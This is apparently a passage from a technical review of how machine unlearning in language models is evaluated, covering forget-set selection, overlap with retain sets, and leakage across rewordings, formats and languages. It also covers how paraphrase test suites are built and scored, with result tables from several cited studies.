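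Jha and colleagues found that lyrics turn up in many places besides lyrics sites. Parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, an answer on a programming forum and a review of a sandwich. In one training corpus, matching strings of five words cover 94.2% of the song, and matching strings of 25 words cover 56.4%, across at least 147 documents. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appears, in seven-word strings, in a corpus compiled before the song came out, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910. Even deleting every exact match may not be enough. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which models completed texts word for word although the exact strings were missing from their training data.

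CleanSlate tests recitation by splitting each work into overlapping passages. The model sees 100 characters and must produce the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if the model gives the exact continuation a probability of at least one in a thousand. Each unlearning request names 50 works that the model can partly recite. A successful method makes their passages unextractable without affecting other songs and books or the model's factual knowledge about the requested works.

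Jha and colleagues chose the forget set in four ways. Two used keyword search on different training corpora, and a third searched for exact string matches. The fourth used the test passages, which no real developer would have, to see what happens when the forget set covers everything in the test. They then ran three unlearning methods on each forget set: RMU; SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO; and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an altered version of its own predictions. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the fall in extractable passages from works requested for removal, and the second is the fall for other works. Both are averages over three models.

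| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, first corpus | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Keyword search, second corpus | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact-match search | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| The test passages | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

The forget sets found by keyword search gave 10.5% suppression with SimNPO but 98.2% with UNDIAL, so testing SimNPO alone would have suggested that keyword search finds the wrong text. A single result, weak or strong, therefore doesn't prove whether the forget set was good or poor. Comparisons down a column are less secure than comparisons along a row, because the forget sets differ in size and a larger set means more training steps.

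None of the combinations is selective. Even with the test passages as the forget set, SimNPO removed 99.4% of the requested passages and 86.3% of the others, averaged over all six models. Scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 15.9 percentage points. Jha and colleagues suspect that the works share supporting text in the training corpus. Training against so many lyrics might also make a model worse at reciting anything, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Testing only the 50 requested works would have given an almost perfect result.

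### Rare records and famous facts

Evaluators often draw the forget set at random from the training data, but real requests aren't a random sample, and some records are harder to remove than others. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, illustrate this with phone numbers in the Enron emails. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while Allentown's, 484, appears once. A random forget set will contain many Houston numbers and almost certainly omit the one from Allentown.

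"Minority" in this paper means any value that is rare in the training data, which may or may not correspond to a social group. Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of equal size. One was random. Another used the same emails but replaced every area code with the rarest one, so that any difference in the result had to come from the code. The third consisted of real emails with rare codes. The measure was how well an attacker could tell forget-set texts from unseen ones, compared with the same attack on a retrained model:

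$$\text{privacy leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}(U) - \text{AUC}(R)}{\text{AUC}(R)}$$

AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random forget-set text above a random unseen one. $U$ is the unlearned model, and $R$ is the retrained one. A value of zero means this attack does equally well on both models. A negative value means the unlearned model has forgotten too much.

Leakage was at least 20% higher for the altered or rare emails in most combinations of unlearning method, attack, dataset and model. The paper's abstract omits "most", but its results include clear exceptions. With gradient ascent on Llama-2, one attack gave −0.625 for the random set and −0.517 for the rare emails, so the random set was further from the retrained model.

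Much of the gap also exists before unlearning starts. When Wei and colleagues did no unlearning on GPT-2, the smaller model, the same attack gave 0.300 for random emails and 0.524 for rare ones. After NegGrad+, a version of gradient difference, the figures were 0.293 and 0.511. Since the method barely changed either figure, the gap between random and rare emails probably reflects how strongly the model had memorised the rare records. A person with a rare record is exposed in both cases, but the cause matters to a developer deciding what to fix. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result of the three forget sets.

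For facts, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *The Silence of the Facts*. Their benchmark, UNLamb, contains 11,600 questions drawn from Wikidata, each ranked by how many people view its subject's Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned Llama models on all the facts, then unlearned either the least popular or the most popular 10%. The table shows the word overlap between the 8-billion-parameter model's answers and the correct ones, first on the forget set and then on the retain set.

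| Method | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.19 / 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.60 |

The results in Borisiuk and colleagues' table are more mixed than their conclusion that popular facts are harder to unlearn. Gradient difference and RMU left popular facts largely intact, but gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, and did more damage to performance on the retain set. The outcome also depends heavily on the settings. With 15% of the facts in the forget set, doubling the learning rate for gradient ascent cut the score on rare facts from 0.94 to 0.02 and also destroyed performance on the retain set.

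UNLamb has no retrained model, so for a claim about data, the model's scores before fine-tuning can serve as a rough reference. The 8-billion-parameter model initially scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of the facts and 0.05 on the least popular 15%. A model fine-tuned without the popular facts would presumably still get about half of them right. Against that reference, NPO's 0.41 on popular facts is a little too low, while its 0.76 on rare facts is far too high. By this measure, NPO did worse on the rare facts, as Wei and colleagues would predict. For a claim about knowledge, 0.41 on popular facts is still a substantial leak.

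A score for a random forget set describes an average request, so it can be too high or too low for a request about a private individual or a famous novel. Evaluators can at least report results for rare and common material separately, just as they can report separate leak rates for different types of prompt.

### Facts that belong to both sets

One forget-set article in MUSE gives 1472 as the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland, and the retain set contains the same fact. A model retrained without the forget articles would still give this date, and so should a correctly unlearned model. But a test that counts every right answer as a leak would mark the correct date as a failure.

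The size of the error depends on how much the sets share. Suppose a share $s$ of the forget prompts asks about facts that are also in the retain set. If the retrained model answers those correctly at rate $a$ and the rest at rate $b$, its score on the whole test is

$$sa + (1-s)b$$

In an invented example, a third of the prompts are shared, $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 3%. The retrained model scores 32%. An unlearned model that matches it perfectly also scores 32%, so it seems to retain a third of the forget set. A method that removes the shared facts along with the rest might score 3%, and developers who choose by this score will prefer it, even though it has destroyed knowledge it was supposed to preserve.

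In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that about a third of the facts in MUSE's forget sets also appear in its retain sets. Their tool, LUCID, uses a language model to turn each text into a list of facts, each with two entities and a relation, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School". It then removes any forget-set fact that also appears in the retain set. This cut the news facts from 24,763 to 16,912 and the Harry Potter facts from 41,123 to 27,254. Another language model then wrote roughly four questions for each remaining fact.

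On the news data, removing the shared facts reduced the number of apparent leaks by 71–73%, depending on the unlearning method. Part of that drop came from shrinking the test from 126,224 questions to 69,609. As a share of the questions asked, leaks fell by about half. For gradient ascent with a penalty that protects the retain set, the rate fell from 10.5% to 5.3%. In Jiang and colleagues' results, the shared facts raised the scores for remembered knowledge and so made unlearning look less effective, although they write in one passage that overlap makes it look more effective than it is.

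In a manual check, 76% of the facts LUCID extracted from the news text and 61% of those from Harry Potter were accurate. LUCID also compares facts by exact match, so it misses a shared fact if it labels the relation differently in the two texts. The true overlap could therefore be larger or smaller than a third.

The same lists show that MUSE tests little of the forget set. Its questions cover 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the Harry Potter facts, by a generous count that only requires both entities to appear. Of the 2,922 Harry Potter facts covered, 2,449 are also in the retain set. Jiang and colleagues report that LUCID finds over a hundred times as many leaks as MUSE, but this is mostly because LUCID has more questions. Before unlearning, MUSE found 33 leaks with 100 news questions (33%), while LUCID found 4,688 with 69,609 questions (about 7%). The longer test is better at locating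 particular leaks, but it doesn't show that the model leaks more often.

If a retrained model exists, the evaluator can subtract its leak rate to correct for overlap without finding the shared facts. Otherwise, the evaluator has to remove those facts or design the evaluation to avoid them. *LUME*, a later benchmark, avoids the overlap by using newly generated short novels. Neither remedy is enough for a claim about knowledge. If the same fact is on both the list to forget and the list to keep, the request contradicts itself, and the developer has to decide which instruction to follow.

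### Duplicate questions and a forget set the model never learned

Overlap can also arise accidentally from how a dataset is stored. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, audited tests for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One popular dataset, MMBench, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the answer options in a different order.

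Suppose an evaluator draws 100 rows at random for the forget set and 900 for the retain set. If a forget question appears four times in the dataset, each of the other three copies has about a 21% chance of landing in the retain set. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.79^3$, or about half. This agrees with Khan and colleagues, who found duplicates of about half of the forget questions in the retain set. Any method that trains on the retain set then teaches the model the duplicated questions, which it is supposed to forget. A retrained model would also have seen these questions, so it would be correct for the unlearned model to answer them.

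After removing the duplicates, Khan and colleagues checked that the model had learned the forget set by requiring the original model to beat the retrained one by at least 15 percentage points on the forget questions. MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented personal profiles, missed this threshold. The original model answered 18.9% of its forget questions correctly and the retrained model 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points. With only 100 questions, random error is about four or five points, so there was little room to tell a good unlearning method from a bad one.

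Even without duplicates, the retrained models in the main study still answered 77–82% of the forget questions correctly, because the image and general knowledge were enough to answer many of them. The right target for a claim about data was therefore about 80%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Khan and colleagues made 234 unlearned models with six methods and several learning rates. Strong updates pushed accuracy on the forget questions well below the target, and 64 of the models fell below 70% on the retain set. On MMBench, training on random wrong answers gave the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate, and at the highest rate its scores were also the furthest from the retrained model's.

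## What happens when the wording, format or language changes

A forget set usually states each fact in a single form, even when it lists the right facts. Unlearning may stop a model from answering a question about someone's birth year but leave it able to complete a sentence about the birth or pick the year from a list. Models are sensitive to such changes even without unlearning, so a leak in a new form doesn't by itself show a flaw in the unlearning method.

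### One birth year in four forms

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, use the birth year of the novelist Stephen King as an example. A tester could ask for it in four ways:

- An ordinary question, such as "When was Stephen King born?", to which the answer is "1947".
- A sentence with a blank where the year should be. The answer is again "1947".
- A multiple-choice item with 1947 as option A. The answer is "A".
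- A question that tells the model to spell out its answer one character at a time.

Refusal training uses questions about King, so the model may learn to refuse only when a prompt looks like those questions. A fill-in-the-blank sentence looks less like them, and a list of options looks even less like them.

In this study, gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text about King as training data. Both methods lower the probability of particular tokens (words or word fragments). If "1947" becomes less probable after King's name, the model should do worse on both the question and the fill-in-the-blank prompt. But this training never lowered the probability of the letter "A", so the model may still use information it retains about King to choose "A" on a multiple-choice question.

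To test this, Ye and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Let $a_f$ be that probability for prompts of form $f$, with $B$ for the original model and $U$ for the unlearned one. The relative fall is

$$r_f = 1 - \frac{a_f(U)}{a_f(B)}$$

In a preliminary experiment on Llama-3-8B, refusal training lowered scores by 58.12% on questions, 34.03% on fill-in-the-blank items and only about 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent lowered them by 48.95% on fill-in-the-blank items and 20.03% on multiple choice.

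Their benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people, all four forms and two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice items test the same knowledge, as do the ordinary and spelled-out questions, so only the form changes within each pair. Each form also has retain prompts. The table gives Llama's relative falls in per cent, first on forget prompts and then on retain prompts. It repeats the preliminary figures, so they are not separate evidence. DPO here means training the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer.

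| Method | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.1 / 48.1 | 34.0 / 29.1 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 19.2 / 13.9 |
| DPO | 48.9 / 33.0 | 27.3 / 20.4 | 4.5 / 1.2 | 11.6 / 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 / 8.4 | 49.0 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 8.4 | 14.6 / 4.2 |
| NPO | 46.8 / 6.4 | 53.4 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 6.9 | 17.3 / 5.3 |
| Concept redirection | 71.5 / 3.5 | 59.6 / 7.8 | 24.5 / 3.1 | 28.7 / 1.8 |

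Refusal training looks much less successful when the retain figures are included, because most of its 58.1% fall on questions also occurred on questions about people the model was not supposed to forget. The model had largely learned to refuse questions in general. Gradient ascent and NPO were more selective, and their effects still differed between questions and multiple choice after subtracting the fall on retain prompts to account for general damage. For NPO, the remaining fall was 40 percentage points for questions but only 13 for multiple choice.

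Multiple-choice scores also have a floor, since guessing gives 25% if the items have four options. Llama started at 71.5%, so complete forgetting should lower its accuracy by at most 65% relative to that score. Gradient ascent achieved about 31% of the possible drop, still well below its 49% on blanks. Feng and colleagues found that scoring the same item by the answer's text instead of its letter can change the result again.

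The spelled-out questions are better evidence for the explanation about tokens, because they offer no options to choose from. Gradient ascent on Llama cut the probability of the correct answer by 42.5% for ordinary answers but only 14.6% for spelled-out ones. NPO on Mistral had the opposite pattern, with drops of 53.1% for ordinary answers and 79.5% for spelled-out ones, but mostly because the model had become worse at spelling out answers about anyone. Spelled-out answers on the retain prompts also fell by 71.6%.

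Test format also affects whether an evaluation detects damage to abilities the model should keep. Refusal training and DPO barely changed Llama's scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, both multiple-choice tests, but significantly lowered its scores on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer.

### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues' own method, concept redirection (ROCR), changes what a name refers to in the model. To make the model forget King, they run five sentences containing his name through it and record the average activations at the end of the name in one layer. They do the same for a replacement, such as Donald Trump, then adjust that layer's weights so that the pattern for King produces the representation of Trump. When asked for King's first novel, the altered model named *The Art of the Deal*. A mathematical constraint, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, keeps the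 adjustment from affecting other inputs. The method needs no training and takes 21 seconds per person, while DPO takes up to 40 minutes.

On Llama, redirection produced the largest fall in every form. It also did the least damage to retain prompts in every form except multiple choice, where DPO did less. On Mistral, NPO produced a larger fall on blanks (55.2% against 44.9%), but it also caused a 31.6% fall on the retain prompts, compared with 6.4% for redirection. Redirection narrows the gap between forms without closing it, since the probability of the right multiple-choice answer on Llama was still 54.0%. It also relies on the name appearing in the text. Ye and colleagues' published examples all include King's name, so they don't show what would happen if a user asked about "the author of *Carrie*".

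### Languages and scripts

The Hindi failure mentioned earlier is one result from *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026). Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in the Latin alphabet. They unlearned 20 authors in one language and tested the same facts in the others, using a p-value of 0.1 as the pass mark instead of TOFU's 0.05.

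Most of their analysis uses UNLEARN, a method they had developed earlier. It finds the directions in the model's weights that carry the forget-set facts, separates them from directions needed for other tasks, and removes them. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed in native-script Hindi.

Passing and failing results can be close together. With 400 forget prompts, each p-value implies a particular gap between the truth-ratio curves of the unlearned and retrained models, and any gap above about 0.087 fails:

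| Test language | p-value | Gap before unlearning | Gap after | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.29 | 0.072 | 97% |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.31 | 0.072 | 85% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.27 | 0.076 | 86% |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.174 | 0.26 | 0.078 | 78% |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 0.31 | 0.099 | 69% |

Unlearning in English also removed most of the gap in Hindi, so the failure is limited. The loss of utility may be more serious, because a developer who tested only in English would report a 3% loss and miss the 31% loss in Hindi.

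Script also affects Aya-23, a model built to be multilingual. After unlearning in English, it failed in native-script Hindi and Chinese but passed in the romanised version of each. Transfer also depends on which language is used for unlearning. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned in Hindi, Llama 3 passed in Hindi but failed clearly in English, with a p-value of 0.002. After English unlearning, the newer Llama 4 had p-values of 0.085 in Hindi and 0.095 in romanised Hindi, so it failed in both at the threshold of 0.1 but would have passed at 0.05.

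Translation errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Lizzo and Heck had bilingual reviewers check 400 examples per language, and between 93.25% and 99.25% preserved the facts and the author's identity, depending on the language. Romanised Hindi passed even though its translations were less accurate (94.25%) than those in native-script Hindi (96.5%).

Lizzo and Heck looked for a cause in the weights and found that the directions UNLEARN identified for each language overlapped considerably. Removing the shared part made the model pass in every language with most of its utility intact, while removing the part specific to one language caused forgetting only in that language. This suggests that a model stores a fact partly in a common form and partly in forms tied to a language or script. However, UNLEARN itself defined the two parts, and the facts were fictional and added by fine-tuning,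 so the model may store facts from its original training differently.

The main analysis uses one method, and the authors acknowledge that the size of the failure may not carry over to others. The failure was much larger with FLAT, a method that trains only on forget data. Unlearning in English reduced Llama 3's gap in English from 0.29 to 0.09, a narrow failure, but barely changed the gap in Spanish, from 0.27 to 0.26. The other standard methods also failed in Spanish, but most had already failed badly in English, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of changing the language.

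Unlearning in several languages at once helps. When Lizzo and Heck held out Hindi and unlearned Llama 4 in the other languages together, its Hindi p-value rose to 0.123, which passes the test. They report an improvement for every held-out language, but their table shows that Aya-23's p-value for Spanish was lower after joint unlearning (0.165) than after unlearning in English alone (0.248).

### Questions that reach the fact indirectly

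Someone can also ask for a consequence of a fact instead of the fact itself. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, GPT-4o combined pairs of facts into questions that don't state the forgotten one. For example, Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe, so one question asks on which continent he held citizenship. A second language model broke each question into steps to check that answering it required both facts.

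The benchmark has six types of indirect question, based on standard patterns of logical inference. A chain question links two facts, as in the French example. An elimination question requires ruling out alternatives, and a backward question requires reasoning from a false consequence to a false premise. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B for three of the six methods tested.

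| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

Indirect questions don't always leak more than direct ones. NPO on Llama was less effective on all six indirect types than on direct questions, but RMU was more effective on four of them. Across the three models and six methods, scores fell less on chain questions than on direct ones in 10 of 18 cases, and less on elimination questions in 12 of 18.

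A model may answer some indirect questions correctly without knowing the forgotten fact. A model that knows nothing about Louis Joseph could guess "Europe" from his name, and an elimination question narrows down the answer. Dividing by the original model's accuracy doesn't remove these guesses, and the benchmark has no retrained model to show how common they are. Llama's original accuracy on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case must also have been below two-thirds, because one method, attention shifting, raised it by 54.8%.

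### Yes-or-no questions about a face

A tester can ask a vision-language model to name the person in a photograph, or supply a name and ask whether it is right. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried both on Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They chose ten celebrities the model could recognise and made it unlearn three of them. The table shows how often the model recognised the three forgotten celebrities, then the seven retained ones.

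| Method | Name the person | Same request reworded | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77% / 81% | 83% / 81% | 98% / 99% |
| SimNPO | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% | 85% / 47% |
| UNDIAL | 0% / 3% | 0% / 5% | 64% / 83% |
| RAZOR | 6% / 40% | 7% / 41% | 93% / 95% |
| MMUnlearner | 0% / 87% | 0% / 91% | 41% / 99% |
| HFRU | 0% / 99% | 0% / 100% | 4% / 99% |

For these five methods, rewording the request made almost no difference, so a test of paraphrases alone would have found no leak. The yes-or-no questions changed the verdict on four of them. The original model also scored 21 points higher on yes-or-no questions, but that difference is far too small to explain the 87-point gap with RAZOR.

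SimNPO and UNDIAL are poor examples of forgetting, whatever the prompt, because they left the model unable to name the people it should still know. Their yes-or-no scores are also hard to interpret because the test counts "yes" as recognition, so a model that always answers yes would appear to remember everyone. MMUnlearner gives clearer evidence of a leak, since the model still named most retained people but accepted the correct name for 41% of the photographs of people it was meant to forget.

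HFRU, from the same research group, changes only the part of the model that processes images and penalises answers containing words associated with the target. It almost closed the gap between formats, but the test included only three forgotten people. Its yes-or-no result was 4% for forgotten people and 99% for retained ones, which a model that always gave the same answer couldn't produce.

HFRU, ROCR and UNLEARN all aim to change how the model represents the target, which may be why they transfer better than methods that train the model to avoid particular answers. The evidence for each method comes from the group that developed it.

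### Separating leaks from ordinary brittleness

Scores taken only after unlearning can misrank prompt forms by how much knowledge was removed. In the ORT results, gradient ascent lowered the probability Llama gave the correct answer from 46.1% to 26.5% on questions and from 77.5% to 39.5% on blanks. It removed a larger share of the knowledge on blanks, even though the final score there was higher. Comparing each form with the original model, as $r_f$ does, corrects for this. A deletion claim also requires comparison with the retrained model, whose answers depend on wording too, as Kim and colleagues found with direct and indirect questions.

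Brittleness is easiest to rule out when the original model answers every version of a question well. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) set up such a test with 438 claims from papers in OLMo's training data. They wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and reasoning questions about each claim, discarded those that OLMo couldn't answer reliably, and divided the rest into two sets. They then unlearned one set and tested the model on both.

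On the computer-science claims, OLMo originally answered 94.2% of the first set and 89.2% of the second exactly right. After unlearning the first set with gradient difference, it answered 58.2% and 88.2% exactly right. Ordinary brittleness can't explain the gap, because the second set asks about the same claims and the model had answered it well from the start. With NPO and retain-set training, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 70.3% on the first set but rose from 77.6% to 86.4% on the second.

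Forgetting did spread in some of Paul and colleagues' other runs. With the same method on medical claims, Llama's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the first set and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the second. Claims from retracted papers showed a similar pattern. But the model's general performance also suffered, with MMLU scores falling by 17 points in the medical run and 14 in the retracted-paper run.

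When the language changes, the opposite often happens, and the original model does badly in the new language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one language, had it unlearn 1% of the authors in the same or another language, and asked about them in five languages. Another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

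The version taught in English scored 93 out of 100 in English before unlearning, but only 14 in Chinese, 11 in German, 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish. Unlearning in English, by training the model to prefer refusals, then brought every score to 10 or less. Because scores in the other four languages were already low, the final scores don't by themselves show that forgetting spread from English to those languages.

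The teaching language gives a better test of transfer because the model starts with a high score there. A model taught in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish. Unlearning in English cut this by 55 points, and unlearning in Chinese cut it by only 17. For a model taught in German, the reductions were 41 points from English and 3 from Chinese. Xiang and colleagues found that transfer was generally stronger between languages that share a script or a family, and strongest between those that share both, as English and German do. Even the largest of these reductions left a score of 44.

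A model with a low starting score may still have the fact. When Xiang and colleagues asked the English-taught model questions in German but told it to reply in English, its score rose from 11 to 72. The model could retrieve the fact from a German question but could seldom express it in German. Anyone testing a new language should therefore also ask for the answer in the language in which the model learned the fact.

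## How paraphrase suites are built, scored and read

A paraphrase suite contains several rewordings of each forget prompt, all about the same fact. It tests whether the model can still produce that fact when the wording differs from what the developer used for unlearning. Rewording a question takes little work, because a language model can write a dozen versions in seconds. Testing in a new language or format usually requires new material.

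An evaluator who wants to use one has to:

1. generate rewordings of each question;
2. check that the correct answer hasn't changed;
3. keep the rewordings out of the unlearning data;
4. put them to the unlearned model, and to the original and retrained models for comparison;
5. score each response;
6. combine the scores, first for each fact and then across facts.

### Writing and checking the rewordings

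*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) tests an unlearning method of the same name on reworded TOFU questions. The method trains on the retain set while keeping the model's loss on the forget set above a chosen threshold, and it stops raising that loss once it passes the threshold. A GPT model wrote one paraphrase of each question under nine rules. Each paraphrase had to keep the exact meaning, the answer and the type of question (who, what, when), but change the wording and sentence structure. It could copy no more than three words in a row, and could not add or remove information. Choi and colleagues used the paraphrases only for evaluation.

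They then checked all 1,017 pairs of questions automatically. Word overlap between the original and the paraphrase, measured by BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.205, and the similarity of their embeddings averaged 0.929. A good paraphrase should have low overlap and high similarity, but neither score measures whether the answer is still correct.

One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei on 05/11/1991. Choi and colleagues print a paraphrase that gives the birthday as May 11, while the one Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) print in *Cascade* gives November 5. November is more likely, because TOFU writes another author's birthday of 8 September as 08/09. If so, the May version describes somebody else, and a model that remembers the author could fail it, which would make unlearning look better than it is. Another of the SAUL paraphrases makes its question easier.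 The original asks what an author identifies as in terms of gender, and the paraphrase asks how she "classifies herself", so the pronouns hint at the answer. Embedding similarity is unlikely to catch either error. A person or a second model that sees both questions next to the reference answer is more likely to notice them.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 forget questions about five lesser-known historical events, including the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. Three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B) each wrote five rewordings of every question. This gives 15 rewordings per question and makes the suite less dependent on one model's phrasing.

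Singh and colleagues also added five paraphrases of each question to the unlearning data, so they had to keep these separate from the test paraphrases. They used a fourth model, Phi-4-mini, to write the training paraphrases. The test wordings are therefore new to the unlearned model, but perhaps not very new, because the same instruction produced both groups and one of the test generators is also a Phi model.

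The suite in *Cascade* tests the model in five ways on each of the 400 forget questions in TOFU's 10% set, and not all five are paraphrases. The examples below all come from the question about the Taipei author.

| Type | Prompts per question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | The TOFU question itself |
| Paraphrase | 1 | "Who is the writer, specializing in leadership topics", born in Taipei on that date? |
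| Indirect | 3 | "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa." |
| Clue | 3 | "Complete the following fact", then the question with its last quarter blanked out |
| Extraction | 3 | "Recover the fact associated with this question", then the full question |

With 11 prompts per question, each tested model must produce 4,400 responses. Yu and colleagues write that every prompt keeps the same target fact, but this is doubtful for indirect prompts and clue prompts. Indirect prompts take the author's name from the reference answer, so when the question is about the author's identity, the prompt already contains the answer. When the question is about a parent's job, "Tell me about" the author doesn't call for that fact, so leaving it out doesn't show that the model forgot it. In a clue prompt, the blank replaces the end of the question, so the natural way to fill it is to finish the question, not to give the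 author's name. A low leak rate on these two types is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than a low rate on a real paraphrase.

### Why word overlap fails on reworded questions

Many benchmarks score a response by ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its recall form,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\text{number of words in the longest shared sequence}}{\text{number of words in the reference answer}}$$

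Suppose the reference is "Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds". The response "Challenger broke apart after 90 seconds" is wrong but contains five of the reference's six words, so it scores 0.83. The response "One minute and thirteen seconds into the flight" is right but contains only one of them, so it scores 0.17. An evaluator who counts low scores as forgetting would wrongly conclude that the model remembers the fact in the first case and has forgotten it in the second.

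Rewording a question makes overlap with the reference answer a less reliable measure of what a model knows. The model tends to pick up the new phrasing, so its overlap with the old reference falls even if the fact is the same. Reference answers also often repeat part of the question, so a model that knows nothing can get some overlap by repeating it too.

The *Cascade* results illustrate the second problem. The tested method, also called Cascade, weakens the internal activations that respond most strongly to forget data, compresses the model's representation of that data, and makes the forget answers less probable. PDU, one of its competitors, optimises forgetting under a fixed limit on how much performance on the retain set may drop. A response counts as an exact match if it contains the reference answer or a known variant of it. The averages give each of the five types equal weight.

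| Model | Exact match, all types | Exact match, extraction | ROUGE-L, all types | ROUGE-L, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.27% | 17.75% | 0.445 | 0.589 |
| Retrained | 0.32% | 0.50% | 0.304 | 0.360 |
| SimNPO | 5.38% | 9.42% | 0.414 | 0.530 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 1.50% | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.268 | 0.311 |
| PDU | 0.35% | 1.00% | 0.230 | 0.301 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

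Results vary with query type. The original model gave an exact match on 17.75% of extraction prompts and must have averaged about 7% on the other four types. SimNPO leaked at 9.4% on extraction prompts and about 4.4% on the rest.

Exact match is a coarse measure here, though. The original model had trained on all of these answers and still matched on only 9.27% of prompts, probably because TOFU's answers are full sentences that a model can easily phrase another way. NPO's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. Yu and colleagues make a similar point and take NPO's ROUGE-L of 0.268 as a sign that exact match can miss partial recovery. But the retrained model, which was never trained on the forget set, scored 0.304, so NPO shows no excess leakage relative to that reference.

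Cascade's score of 0.043 may be the best result in the table for a suppression claim, but it is too low to support a deletion claim because it is far below the retrained model's score.

### Model judges

An alternative is to ask another language model whether the response is correct. Singh and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked for a yes or no. When they replaced ROUGE with this judge on RWKU, the ranking of the unlearning methods changed.

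A study with six raters and 360 responses, drawn from all the methods in the main comparison, tested which score people agree with. Across its possible cut-offs, ROUGE-L did poorly at separating the responses that people considered correct from the others, while the judge separated them almost perfectly.

That result probably overstates the judge's accuracy. The raters saw its verdict before saying whether it was right, which makes agreement more likely than if they had rated the responses independently. The paper also reports that all six raters agreed with each other on 96.7% of responses, but this figure doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. The answers in this dataset are also specific dates, names and places, and it is harder to judge whether a long, vague answer reveals a fact. Even so, ROUGE fails on short factual answers for reasons that anyone can check by hand.

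Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge for their reworded TOFU questions. The table gives the percentage of forget prompts that each model answered correctly. The BLUR method treats forgetting and retention as two nested optimisation problems.

| Model | 1% set, original | 1% set, reworded | 10% set, original | 10% set, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5 | 50.0 | 84.5 | 67.0 |
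| BLUR | 36.0 | 49.0 | 28.8 | 27.0 |
| PDU | 8.3 | 36.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| SAUL | about 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

(The paper prints SAUL's first score as 0.01. That can't be a percentage, since the 1% set has only 40 questions and five runs can't produce an average so small, so it is presumably a fraction.)

Judging by the original questions, PDU seemed to have removed nearly everything from the 1% set. After PDU, the model answered about 3 of the 40 original questions correctly, but about 15 of the reworded ones. Compared with the starting model, PDU cut the score by 90% on the original wording and by 27% on the new wording. BLUR barely lowered the score on the reworded questions.

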